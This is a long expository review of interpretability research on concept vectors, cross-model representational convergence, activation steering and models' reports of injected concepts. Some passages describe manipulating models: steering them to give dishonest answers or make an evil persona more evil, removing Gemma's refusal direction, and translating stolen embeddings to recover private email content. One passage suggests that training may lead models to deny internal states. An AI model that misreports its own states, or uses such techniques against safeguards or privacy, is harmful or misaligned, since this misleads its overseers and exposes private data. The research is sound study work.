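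In the 2025 experiments, the 70B model often had the correct concept vector on open-ended questions that it answered incorrectly. These errors don't show that the model doesn't use its representation of the concept, because it could be using the representation and failing at a later step. For example, it might represent that the prompt asks for an opposite but be unable to produce the opposite of that particular word.

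### Removing the heads

Patching one attention head at a time can miss heads that work only in combination, so removing many at once is a better test of whether a model needs them. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 17 models, including Llama, Qwen and Phi-4, in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*. The models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA → B, with words in place of the letters. The researchers gave each head a new concept score for how consistently it represented a pattern across English words, German words and symbols, and across open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They then removed heads in order of score and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

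Removing the heads with the highest concept scores did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models. The extra loss of accuracy peaked at 20.7 percentage points, with 19.5% of the heads removed. Removing heads in order of causal effect gave a peak of 42.6 points, with only 12.5% removed. The heads with consistent representations therefore seem to contribute more than the patching experiments suggested, though less than the function-vector heads.

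This evidence is also limited because removing 19.5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 70B means removing about 1,000, many of which probably have only modest concept scores or are also function-vector heads. The random heads were not matched by layer, so part of the damage could come from removing heads in more important layers. A head can also output several kinds of information, so we can't tell from removing it whether the model needed the head's representation of the pattern or something else. A narrower test would remove only the directions in these heads' outputs that distinguish one relation from another.

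The researchers also removed 130 heads from Llama 3.1 70B that mainly attend to repeated symbols. The model's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but a classifier could still identify the pattern on every trial from the outputs of later concept-vector heads. A model can get worse at a task without losing its representation of the underlying pattern.

### Why would a model have both?

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. Concept-vector heads might detect which relation the prompt calls for, and function-vector heads might then carry it out in the required format. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads might be a backup that has little effect while the function-vector heads are working. The two kinds of heads are in similar layers, which fits the backup explanation somewhat better, since detection would have to come before execution. Researchers could test the backup explanation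 by removing the function-vector heads and patching the concept-vector heads again, which should then have a larger causal effect. They could test the detection explanation by removing the concept-vector heads, which should change what the function-vector heads output.

Models may have more than two ways to represent a task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared function vectors from examples with those from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Of the 20 most effective attention heads for each kind of vector, only 7 were the same in two Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in two with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually improved accuracy more than adding either one. But adding one vector twice sometimes worked equally well, so part of the benefit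 probably came from stronger steering rather than different information.

The search for concept vectors could also have missed some invariant representations. The researchers looked for heads that represent all seven relations consistently, which would exclude a head that does so only for antonyms. Their method depends on cosine similarity, so it may miss a relation that a model represents along a curve.

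This second limitation matters for "next" and "previous", the relations for which the 2025 paper found no invariant representation. No head in Llama 3.1 70B had a concept score above 0.16 for either relation, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for relations between words. Yet the model answered 98% of questions correctly when naming the next or previous item in a familiar list, such as the days of the week, and 62% when finding the item before or after a marker in an arbitrary sequence. The model can evidently do well on familiar lists without a shared representation that this method can detect.

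The lack of a shared representation may instead limit how well the model generalises. The researchers gave it puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" It solved 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with a slightly shuffled alphabet that the prompt spelled out, and none when the alphabet was shuffled more. They argue that the model relies on memorised lists because it has no general concept of "next". But 35% is low even for the normal alphabet, so the model may also struggle with the puzzles for other reasons. A more informative test would compare many relations and check whether those with higher concept scores also transfer better to unfamiliar material.

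## Do separately trained models arrive at the same geometry?

Researchers can translate some representations between separately trained models, and even language and image models arrange their inputs in partly similar ways. This might seem surprising, since a single model can represent "opposite" differently in open and multiple-choice questions. Researchers disagree about how far the similarity goes and where it comes from.

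### Comparing models without matching their coordinates

Because the axes of a model's activation space are arbitrary, the 1,507th entry of a vector in one model has no counterpart in another. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts and help search engines find similar documents. When two embedding models built on different pretrained networks processed the same text, the average cosine similarity of their vectors was between −0.03 and 0.04. For pairs built on BERT, it was between 0.38 and 0.68, probably because later training left BERT's axes roughly in place.

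To compare the geometry of two separately trained models, researchers run both on the same inputs, compute how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, and compare the two tables of similarities. Rotating a model's whole space changes its coordinates but not these similarities, so two models can match even if their coordinates differ.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the tables as a whole. It first centres each table, which removes the effect of the average activation, and then computes the cosine similarity between the centred tables $\bar{K}$ and $\bar{L}$:

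$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar{K}_{ij}\bar{L}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar{K}_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar{L}_{ij}^2}}$$

Nearest-neighbour overlap leaves out most of the similarity table. For each input, researchers list the $k$ most similar inputs in each model and compute the share that appears on both lists. They then average this share over all inputs. Suppose an image model processes five photographs and a language model processes their captions. Each model places the five items along a line, at positions invented for this example.

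| Item | Position in image model | Position in language model | Two nearest in image model | Two nearest in language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 1 |
| Horse | 3 | 5 | dog, cat | tractor, car | 0 |
| Tractor | 7 | 6 | car, horse | horse, car | 1 |
| Car | 8 | 8 | tractor, horse | tractor, horse | 1 |

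The overlap is 0.8. Random lists would overlap by 0.5 on average, because each list contains two of the four other items. If we used only the nearest neighbour, the overlap would be 0.6. CKA is 0.91, because both models put the pets far from the vehicles, which affects the score more than where they put the horse. How similar the two models appear therefore depends on the measure.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

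*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are shadows of the same reality, and larger models recover more of that reality.

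To test this, the researchers took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, then measured how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with its caption's, using the pair of layers that matched best. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other.

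The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16, meaning that fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours matched on average. By chance, about 0.1 of a neighbour would match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that several pressures in training could cause models to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models that learn more tasks have fewer options. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to find something close to it. Training also favours simple solutions, which could stop large models from using their extra capacity to represent the same things in different, complicated ways.

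The researchers also give a mathematical argument for what models might converge on. Some models learn to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't. In an ideal case, the dot product of two items' vectors then depends on how much more often they occur together than they would by chance:

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

If red and orange occurred together four times as often as by chance, the first term would be log 4, or about 1.4. If every event also had exactly one photograph and one description, red and orange would occur together equally often in photographs and in text, so an image model and a language model would learn the same dot products. To check this on real data, Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from pixels that were close together in photographs and others from language models' representations of colour words. Both kinds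 of map roughly matched how similar colours look to people.

Real photographs and descriptions do not correspond one-to-one, however. The researchers point out that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a photograph. They expect representations to converge only to the extent that images and text contain the same information.

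### Translating without a dictionary

Jha and colleagues tested a stronger version of the hypothesis for text. If two embedding models arrange texts in the same shape, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's without knowing which vectors represent the same text. Their method, vec2vec, learns this translation from one model's vectors for a million texts and the other model's vectors for a million different texts.

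Vec2vec maps both models' vectors into a common space and from there into either model's own space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and vec2vec learns to make them indistinguishable. It could still translate the vector of a text about cats into a plausible vector for a text about cars, so it also learns to recover the original vector after translating there and back, and to keep the vectors of similar texts similar.

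The researchers then checked how often the translated vector was closest to the correct text's vector. The table gives the range across pairs of models built on different pretrained networks.

| Material | Candidates | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Questions and answers, to or from CLIP (a model trained on images and captions) | 8,192 | 0–72% |

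Random guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 attempts on most of these tests. With no matched pairs to learn from, vec2vec could succeed only because the two sets of vectors had similar shapes. Removing the requirement to preserve similarities reduced accuracy from 91% to 0% for one pair of models. The worse results on medical records suggest either that the models differ more on specialised text or that vec2vec had learned too little about it.

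However, these embedding models were all trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, and the training texts for vec2vec came from the same collection. Training vec2vec is also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. The experiment is strong evidence of a shared geometry for ordinary English text, but not for every kind of model or data.

### Matching individual concepts

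Two models' representation spaces can have a similar overall shape even if the models represent particular concepts differently. To match individual features, researchers can run both models on the same inputs and look for features in each that respond to the same ones. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues that did this with neurons in vision models and found "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of models.

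A failure to match features is harder to interpret when they come from sparse autoencoders. One autoencoder might learn a single feature for France while another learns separate features for French politics and French food, even if the underlying models represent France identically. A successful match is also limited evidence of shared geometry, because two features could respond to the same texts but relate differently to the other features in their models.

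The J-lens avoids the first problem because each of its vectors corresponds to a word in the vocabulary, so researchers know in advance which vectors to compare. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared these vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. Between models from different families, CKA rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, and shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. But the vectors that the models use to score output words had a CKA of 0.64, so much of the agreement could come from the vocabulary rather than processing in the middle layers.

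Murphy and Brostow then found the rotation that best matched two models' vectors for 6,000 words and used it to transfer vectors for other words. Steering with these transferred vectors was 92% as effective as steering with vectors from the best unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. Two models could behave identically and still differ by such a stretch, so identical behavior wouldn't guarantee that a rotation works nearly as well. The models' J-lens vectors are therefore approximately the same by the stricter standard, under which only rotations and uniform scaling count as changes of coordinates.

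The rotation also worked between language and vision. The researchers took the vector for "elephant" minus "dog" from a text-only Llama model and rotated it into the part of Qwen3-VL that processes images. When they added the rotated vector to Qwen3-VL's activations on a photograph of a dog, the model answered "elephant". This might be because Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, but vectors from language models could also steer image classifiers that had never processed text. Those classifiers still learned from categories that people had named, so they weren't fully independent of language.

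### Do similarity scores exaggerate convergence?

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that standard CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, and that this error grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so this alone can make them look more similar. They also have more layers, which raises the score expected by chance when researchers report the best match across all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, and the best of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

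To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

If the original score were 0.5 and the threshold 0.4, the calibrated score would be only 0.17.

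This correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers also found that models became more similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on local relationships rather than on a common global shape. The correlation of 0.45 is still positive, though, and it measures whether similarity increases with ability, not how similar the models are.

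Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also question the agreement on neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, a photograph of a car might have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. With a million images, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

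When the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million images and captions, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times above chance, but pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 at large scale. One of these pairs was two sizes of the same language model, which we would expect to be similar, but another was two vision models trained with different methods. When they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian account is agreement on broad categories.

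They also found that recent language models, when ranked by their scores on reasoning tests, did not continue the trend towards greater overlap with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. The correlation between overlap and performance on a general-knowledge test was 0.66 with careful human descriptions and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Cutting the descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so their quality seems to matter more than their length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with performance on maths problems.

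With these better captions, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their reply supports a continuing trend in coarse similarity but doesn't address the objection about fine detail. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that neighbour overlap tests only one of the weakest possible claims about agreement, far short of the original hypothesis, which is one of the strongest.

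### The same world or the same data?

Two datasets can have similar statistics even if they have no items in common. People often photograph boats on water and often mention boats and water together, so vision and language models that learned only these associations would both place boats close to water. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) describes the training data of vision and language models as disjoint, but their similarity may be less impressive than that description suggests. Koepke and colleagues say we would expect agreement on broad categories from overlapping internet data.

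Associations in the data often, but not always, reflect the world. Many texts and cartoons show ostriches burying their heads in sand, which real ostriches don't do. If every model placed "ostrich" near "sand" for this reason, their agreement would reflect the data rather than how ostriches behave. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects to inferring a single underlying reality from models' convergence.

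To separate the two explanations, researchers could train models on texts that describe the same facts but have different associations. If the geometry followed the facts, it should stay the same. In Mukherjee and colleagues' bilingual models, a second language moved English concepts, which suggests that the geometry would change at least somewhat. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, different language mixtures produced a similar pattern of sharing across layers, but this doesn't show that individual concepts had the same relations to each other.

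Convergence would be useful even if it came entirely from shared data. Researchers could find a concept vector in an open model and rotate it into another model instead of finding it again there. They would still have to test each vector in the new model, because particular concepts can differ greatly even when the average similarity is high, as the results on medical records suggest. Shared geometry also creates a privacy risk. Someone who steals a database of embeddings may be able to translate them into the space of a familiar model. Using only the translated vectors, Jha and colleagues recovered some information from as many as 80% of a sample of 50 company emails for some pairs of models.

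## What happens when a concept vector is added to a frontier model?

When researchers add a concept vector to a language model's activations, the model usually writes about the concept or acts on it, if the vector is neither too weak nor too strong. They have tested this with hundreds of concepts, and Anthropic has also tested whether its Claude models can report that someone has added a vector. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, mostly belong to companies that don't let outsiders edit activations, so much of the evidence comes from large open models.

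In the best-known demonstration, in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fixed at a very high level. The model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions and sometimes claimed to be the bridge. We can't infer from this one example how many other concepts would work, or how precisely.

### Setting up a steering experiment

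To add a concept vector, researchers have to choose the layers, the token positions and the strength. A negative strength suppresses the concept.

The best choice of layers differs between models. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), steering all the layers tested worked best on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, steering about 70 worked best, but steering a well-chosen half worked about as well.

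The best layers for steering can also differ from the best layers for probing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes to predict which of two tasks Google's Gemma-3-27B would choose. The probes generalised best at layer 32, but steering had its largest effect at layer 23 and worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. The choice may be mostly determined by layer 32, so a probe could still read the preference there, but steering would come too late to change it.

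Researchers choose which tokens to add the vector to according to what they are testing. Davarmanesh and colleagues added their vectors at every position, which suits a concept that should affect the whole answer. Gilg and colleagues wanted to change which of two tasks the model preferred. Adding the vector everywhere would have favoured neither task, so they added it to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other.

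We can't compare steering strengths between studies without knowing the units. Suppose the activations at one layer have an average length of 100 and the concept vector has a length of 10. If researchers measure strength in multiples of the concept vector, a strength of 4 adds a vector of length 40. Gilg and colleagues measured strength as a fraction of the activations' average length, so their highest reported strength of 0.06 would add a vector of length 6.

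Researchers must also decide what counts as success. When the model chooses between two tasks, they can count its choices. For free text, they usually have another language model judge the output. The judge has to check both that the text expresses the concept and that it still makes sense, because otherwise a model that only repeated "bridge" would get a perfect score.

### From no effect to garbled text

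As the strength of an added concept vector increases, a model typically goes from ignoring the concept to expressing it, and then to incoherence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found this pattern when he added concept vectors to Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". At low strengths, the model usually reported nothing unusual. At strengths of 2 and 4, it was most likely to report the thought and name the concept correctly. At higher strengths, the concept dominated the model's answers. With the vector for "vegetables", for example, it answered that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At high enough strengths, it often produced garbled text.

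One likely reason is that transformers rescale each activation before a layer processes it, so a large addition shrinks everything else. Suppose the original activation has a length of 10 and we add a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The sum has a length of about 14, so after rescaling, the original part is 71% as large as it would be without the addition. If the added vector has length 30, the original part shrinks to 32%. When this happens at every position, later layers have much less information about the question.

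The useful range of strengths also varies by concept. Lindsey found that the model failed to report some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others. An experiment that uses one strength for all concepts will therefore tend to underestimate how many the model can report.

A model may also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards "body positions" while it answered a maths question. They found evidence that the model can detect when it has gone off topic and correct itself. Their sparse autoencoder covered only one layer, so they couldn't trace how detection leads to correction.

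### Learning vectors with a recursive feature machine

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested steering on hundreds of concepts in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025; final version published in *Science*, February 2026). They obtained their vectors with a recursive feature machine, which finds the directions that most affect a predictor of the concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also uses this method and defines its main steps.

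The algorithm first fits a nonlinear predictor $f$, which estimates from an activation whether the concept is present. For each training activation $h_i$, it then computes the gradient $\nabla f(h_i)$, a vector of how much the prediction would change if each entry of the activation increased slightly. It combines the gradients into a matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

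The algorithm refits the predictor, giving more weight to differences along the most influential directions, and repeats these steps. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final matrix, the direction in which the predictions are most sensitive on average.

For example, suppose there are two training activations, with gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 9 & -3 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{with average}\quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

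The top eigenvector is (1, 0). The second entry affects each prediction a little, but in opposite directions for the two activations. The matrix would be the same if both gradients had the opposite sign, so we need the labels to tell whether (1, 0) or (−1, 0) means more of the concept.

The method needs little data and little computing time. To find a vector for "conspiracy theorist", the researchers would use 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

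Beaglehole and colleagues compared five ways of finding vectors by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to restate a Python program while steering them towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. The recursive feature machine did best overall, and linear and logistic regression also beat the difference of means. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, produced no valid translations. To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers ran 15 programs that had received the top score. Fourteen passed at least five tests each, and the other worked after they removed an extra bracket.

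This ranking differs from Marks and Tegmark's result for truth, where the difference of means changed the 13B model's answers far more than logistic regression did. All five methods worked about equally well when Beaglehole and colleagues steered the models towards Chinese, German or Spanish. No method seems best for every concept.

The same direction often works for both detecting a concept and steering a model, though it is not obvious that it should. A classifier could separate English from Chinese by script alone, and adding a direction that represents Chinese characters to an activation would not necessarily translate anything. Beaglehole and colleagues call the reason for the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question.

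### Hundreds of concepts

The 512 concepts belong to five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, moods, personas, experts and people who love a particular place. To find a vector for fear of marriage, the researchers asked a model for its thoughts on statements such as "Truth is objective", with and without an instruction to personify someone afraid of marriage, and recorded its activations in both cases. If steering works, the model answers as someone afraid of marriage would, even without the instruction.

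The prompts all ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the assistant's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. Beaglehole and colleagues took each vector from the activations at the closing marker. In their follow-up, Davarmanesh and colleagues tested the other positions on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of concepts they steered successfully.

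| Class | Example | Closing marker | Opening marker | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | buttons | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Lovers of a place | Boston | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | Ada Lovelace | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Experts | medievalist | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | boastful | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Average | | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

For the last column, the researchers used whichever of the four tokens had the highest attention to the instruction at each layer. They then improved the labels by weighting the examples by their attention to the instruction. Telling a model to be afraid of snakes affects its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than its answer to "What color is the sky?", so treating both prompts as equally good examples of the fear makes the vector less accurate. The weighting raised the success rate above 90%, and the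 full method reached about 95%.

A failure to steer is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, because researchers may have looked for the concept in the wrong place. From the closing marker results alone, we might conclude that Llama 3.1 8B has no usable representation of most fears, but the later results show that the researchers had looked in the wrong place.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. According to the UC San Diego article, the researchers found that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". Larger models might represent concepts more clearly, or the token position the researchers chose might suit them better. Since the improved method succeeds on about 95% of concepts in an 8-billion-parameter model, larger models have little room to do better on this benchmark. Testing whether size still helps would require harder concepts.

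### Other languages and mixtures of concepts

Beaglehole and colleagues also report that their concept vectors transfer well between human languages, and steering worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. We would expect this if the middle layers share concepts across languages, as Dumas and colleagues' patching experiments suggest. The finding extends those results from common nouns to more complex ideas, such as moods and fears. It doesn't show that a concept is identical in every language, because a vector could transfer well enough to change an answer without capturing every association the concept has in that language.

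The researchers could also combine concepts by adding their vectors at every layer. For example, they could make a model give dishonest answers in a Shakespearean style. Earlier researchers had reported failures when they added several vectors at the same layer. The simplest explanation for the success is that the vectors overlap little, so adding one barely changes the amount of the other.

Some vectors can express different amounts of a concept. The researchers trained a recursive feature machine on appliance reviews with ratings from 1 to 5, then steered Llama and Gemma as they wrote reviews of 100 "average" items. As they changed the steering strength, the average rating moved gradually between negative and positive, with moderate reviews in between, so the vector did more than switch the models between praise and criticism.

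Steering can also override what a prompt clearly implies. When the researchers asked Llama about the accomplishments of Cam Newton, an American football player, and added a vector for Isaac Newton, the model kept the name Cam Newton but described him as a 17th-century mathematician.

### Emotions, preferences and personas

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues. According to Gilg and colleagues' summary of the main result, the researchers found 171 directions by comparing average activations on stories generated to express different emotions, and these directions causally influence what the model writes. Such a vector could still represent different things. If Claude is writing about a frightened child, for instance, a "fear" vector might represent the child's fear or affect how Claude's own assistant character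 behaves.

Gilg and colleagues studied whether a language model's personas share a representation of preferences. A model can adopt personas that favour different things, such as the default helpful assistant or an evil character. If each persona had its own representation of what it prefers, a preference vector from the assistant wouldn't work for the others.

The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which task each model chose. From these choices, they calculated a score for how much the model favoured each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations. On tasks outside the training set, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and it was only slightly lower when the test tasks came from a new topic. The researchers call the probe's weights a preference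 vector.

A probe could do well by detecting descriptive features, such as whether a task involves harm. To test this, the researchers paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics and included an answer that completed each task. The probe scored the harmless versions higher under Gemma's default persona, but scored the harmful ones higher when Gemma was prompted to be evil. A similar probe trained on text embeddings from another model still scored the harmless tasks higher, so the text alone apparently doesn't explain the reversal.

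The preference vector also controlled choices in Gemma. The researchers added it to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. As the strength increased from −0.06 to 0.06, the probability that Gemma chose the task with the added vector rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Steering only one task had a weaker effect. Among harmless tasks, subtracting the vector from a task changed choices much more than adding it, perhaps because Gemma already favoured most of them.

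They then used the same vector on other personas. The table compares the default assistant with the evil persona and with the average across the six personas they steered.

| Test on Gemma-3-27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the assistant's and the evil persona's preferences | −0.15 |
| Correlation between the assistant probe's predictions and the evil persona's preferences | 0.24 |
| Average probability of choosing the task at strength −0.06, across personas | about 5% |
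| Average probability of choosing the task at strength 0.06, across personas | about 95% |

The positive correlation for the evil persona suggests that the personas share part of a representation for "what this character favours", even though they favour different things. If the probe had only learned what the assistant likes, its predictions for the evil persona should have correlated negatively too. But the correlation is low (0.24), and probes worked better on the persona they were trained on, so much of the information is probably specific to each persona. In open-ended conversation, the same vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

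These results may not apply to every large model. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the preference vector could predict choices but had no comparable effect on them with the methods the researchers tried. A probe trained on Qwen's default persona also predicted almost nothing about the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and vice versa. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to fit several personas into a shared space, whereas a larger one can keep them separate. But the two models also differ in design, since Qwen uses only some of its parameters for each token, so we can't tell whether size is the cause.

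The researchers don't claim that the preference vector is unique, because several orthogonal probes can predict the same preferences. They also don't claim that their results show language models have experiences that feel good or bad. A representation of how favourable something is can influence a choice whether or not the model feels anything.

### Can a model report a planted concept?

A language model can describe its own thoughts fluently because it has learned from people who describe theirs, but its description may have nothing to do with its activations. Lindsey compared such descriptions with a known internal state by adding a concept vector to the model's activations and checking whether the model could report the concept.

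He made the concept vector for a word such as "dust" by recording the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activation for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. He added the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and named the concept correctly.

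Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injected thought, it never reported one. Its true false-positive rate could still be one or two percent, but that would be far below the success rate. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the nine production Claude models that Lindsey tested, but among the others, more capable models didn't consistently do better.

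The model might succeed without any information about its internal state, so Lindsey tested several simpler explanations.

| Simpler explanation | Test | Result for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The vector makes the model answer "yes" to anything | Add it during unrelated questions whose usual answer is "no" | No increase in "yes" answers |
| The model answers "yes" so that it can talk about the concept | Invite it to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | 18% detection in 50 trials |
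| The model infers the concept from what it has already written | Require it to report a thought before naming the concept | About 20% success |
| Any disturbance works equally well | Add random vectors | At most weak detection, even with much larger vectors |

These tests are good evidence that the reports depend on the injected vector and not just on the wording of the question or a tendency to agree. They don't show how much detail the model can access about its internal state. With large random vectors, Opus 4.1 still reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, so it may partly be detecting that something is unusual. It could also have invented many of the other details in its answers, such as a thought feeling like a "gentle intrusion".

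Opus 4.1 detected added concepts much less often when the experiment wasn't explained to it. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, adding a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers seemed to identify the concept. This makes the ability less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to ask about.

### Do open models do it too?

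Researchers have since found similar behaviour in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites three such reports and describes its own experiments with 500 concepts, mainly on Gemma-3-27B. Some of its researchers work at Anthropic, so it isn't a fully independent replication, but others can repeat the experiments on the same models.

With the original prompt, Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen3-235B both detected some injected concepts with no false positives. They still did so when the prompt described injections as rare or penalised any mention of a concept. But Gemma gave false positives when the prompt asked for a story about an AI or used a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob.

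The researchers also tested the "yes" explanation by swapping components between the vectors of easily and rarely detected concepts, along the direction between the two groups' average vectors. If this direction alone determined whether Gemma detected a concept, the swap should also exchange the groups' detection rates.

| Concepts | Original detection rate | Component along the direction exchanged | Everything else exchanged |
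|---|---|---|---|
| Easily detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Gemma's responses to opposite vectors also show that its reports depend on more than a single direction in the vector. If only that direction mattered, and adding the step from "bread" to "justice" made Gemma more likely to report a thought, then adding the reverse step should make it less likely to do so. Yet in 23.3% of tested pairs of easily detected concepts, both steps led Gemma to report a thought.

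The researchers traced detection to two groups of features. Some features soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many different directions. These features suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "no". The features that help the model identify the concept are mostly different and work in later layers.

Training seems to create this mechanism, or at least make it usable. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been added. Early versions of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, couldn't tell the difference either. It could after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Training it only to imitate the better answers didn't help, and neither did preference training with the labels for which answer was better shuffled.

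Training may also hide some of a model's ability to detect injected concepts, possibly because models learn to deny having thoughts, including injected ones. When the researchers removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. But Gemma both detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials.

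### Noticing a disturbance or recognising a thought?

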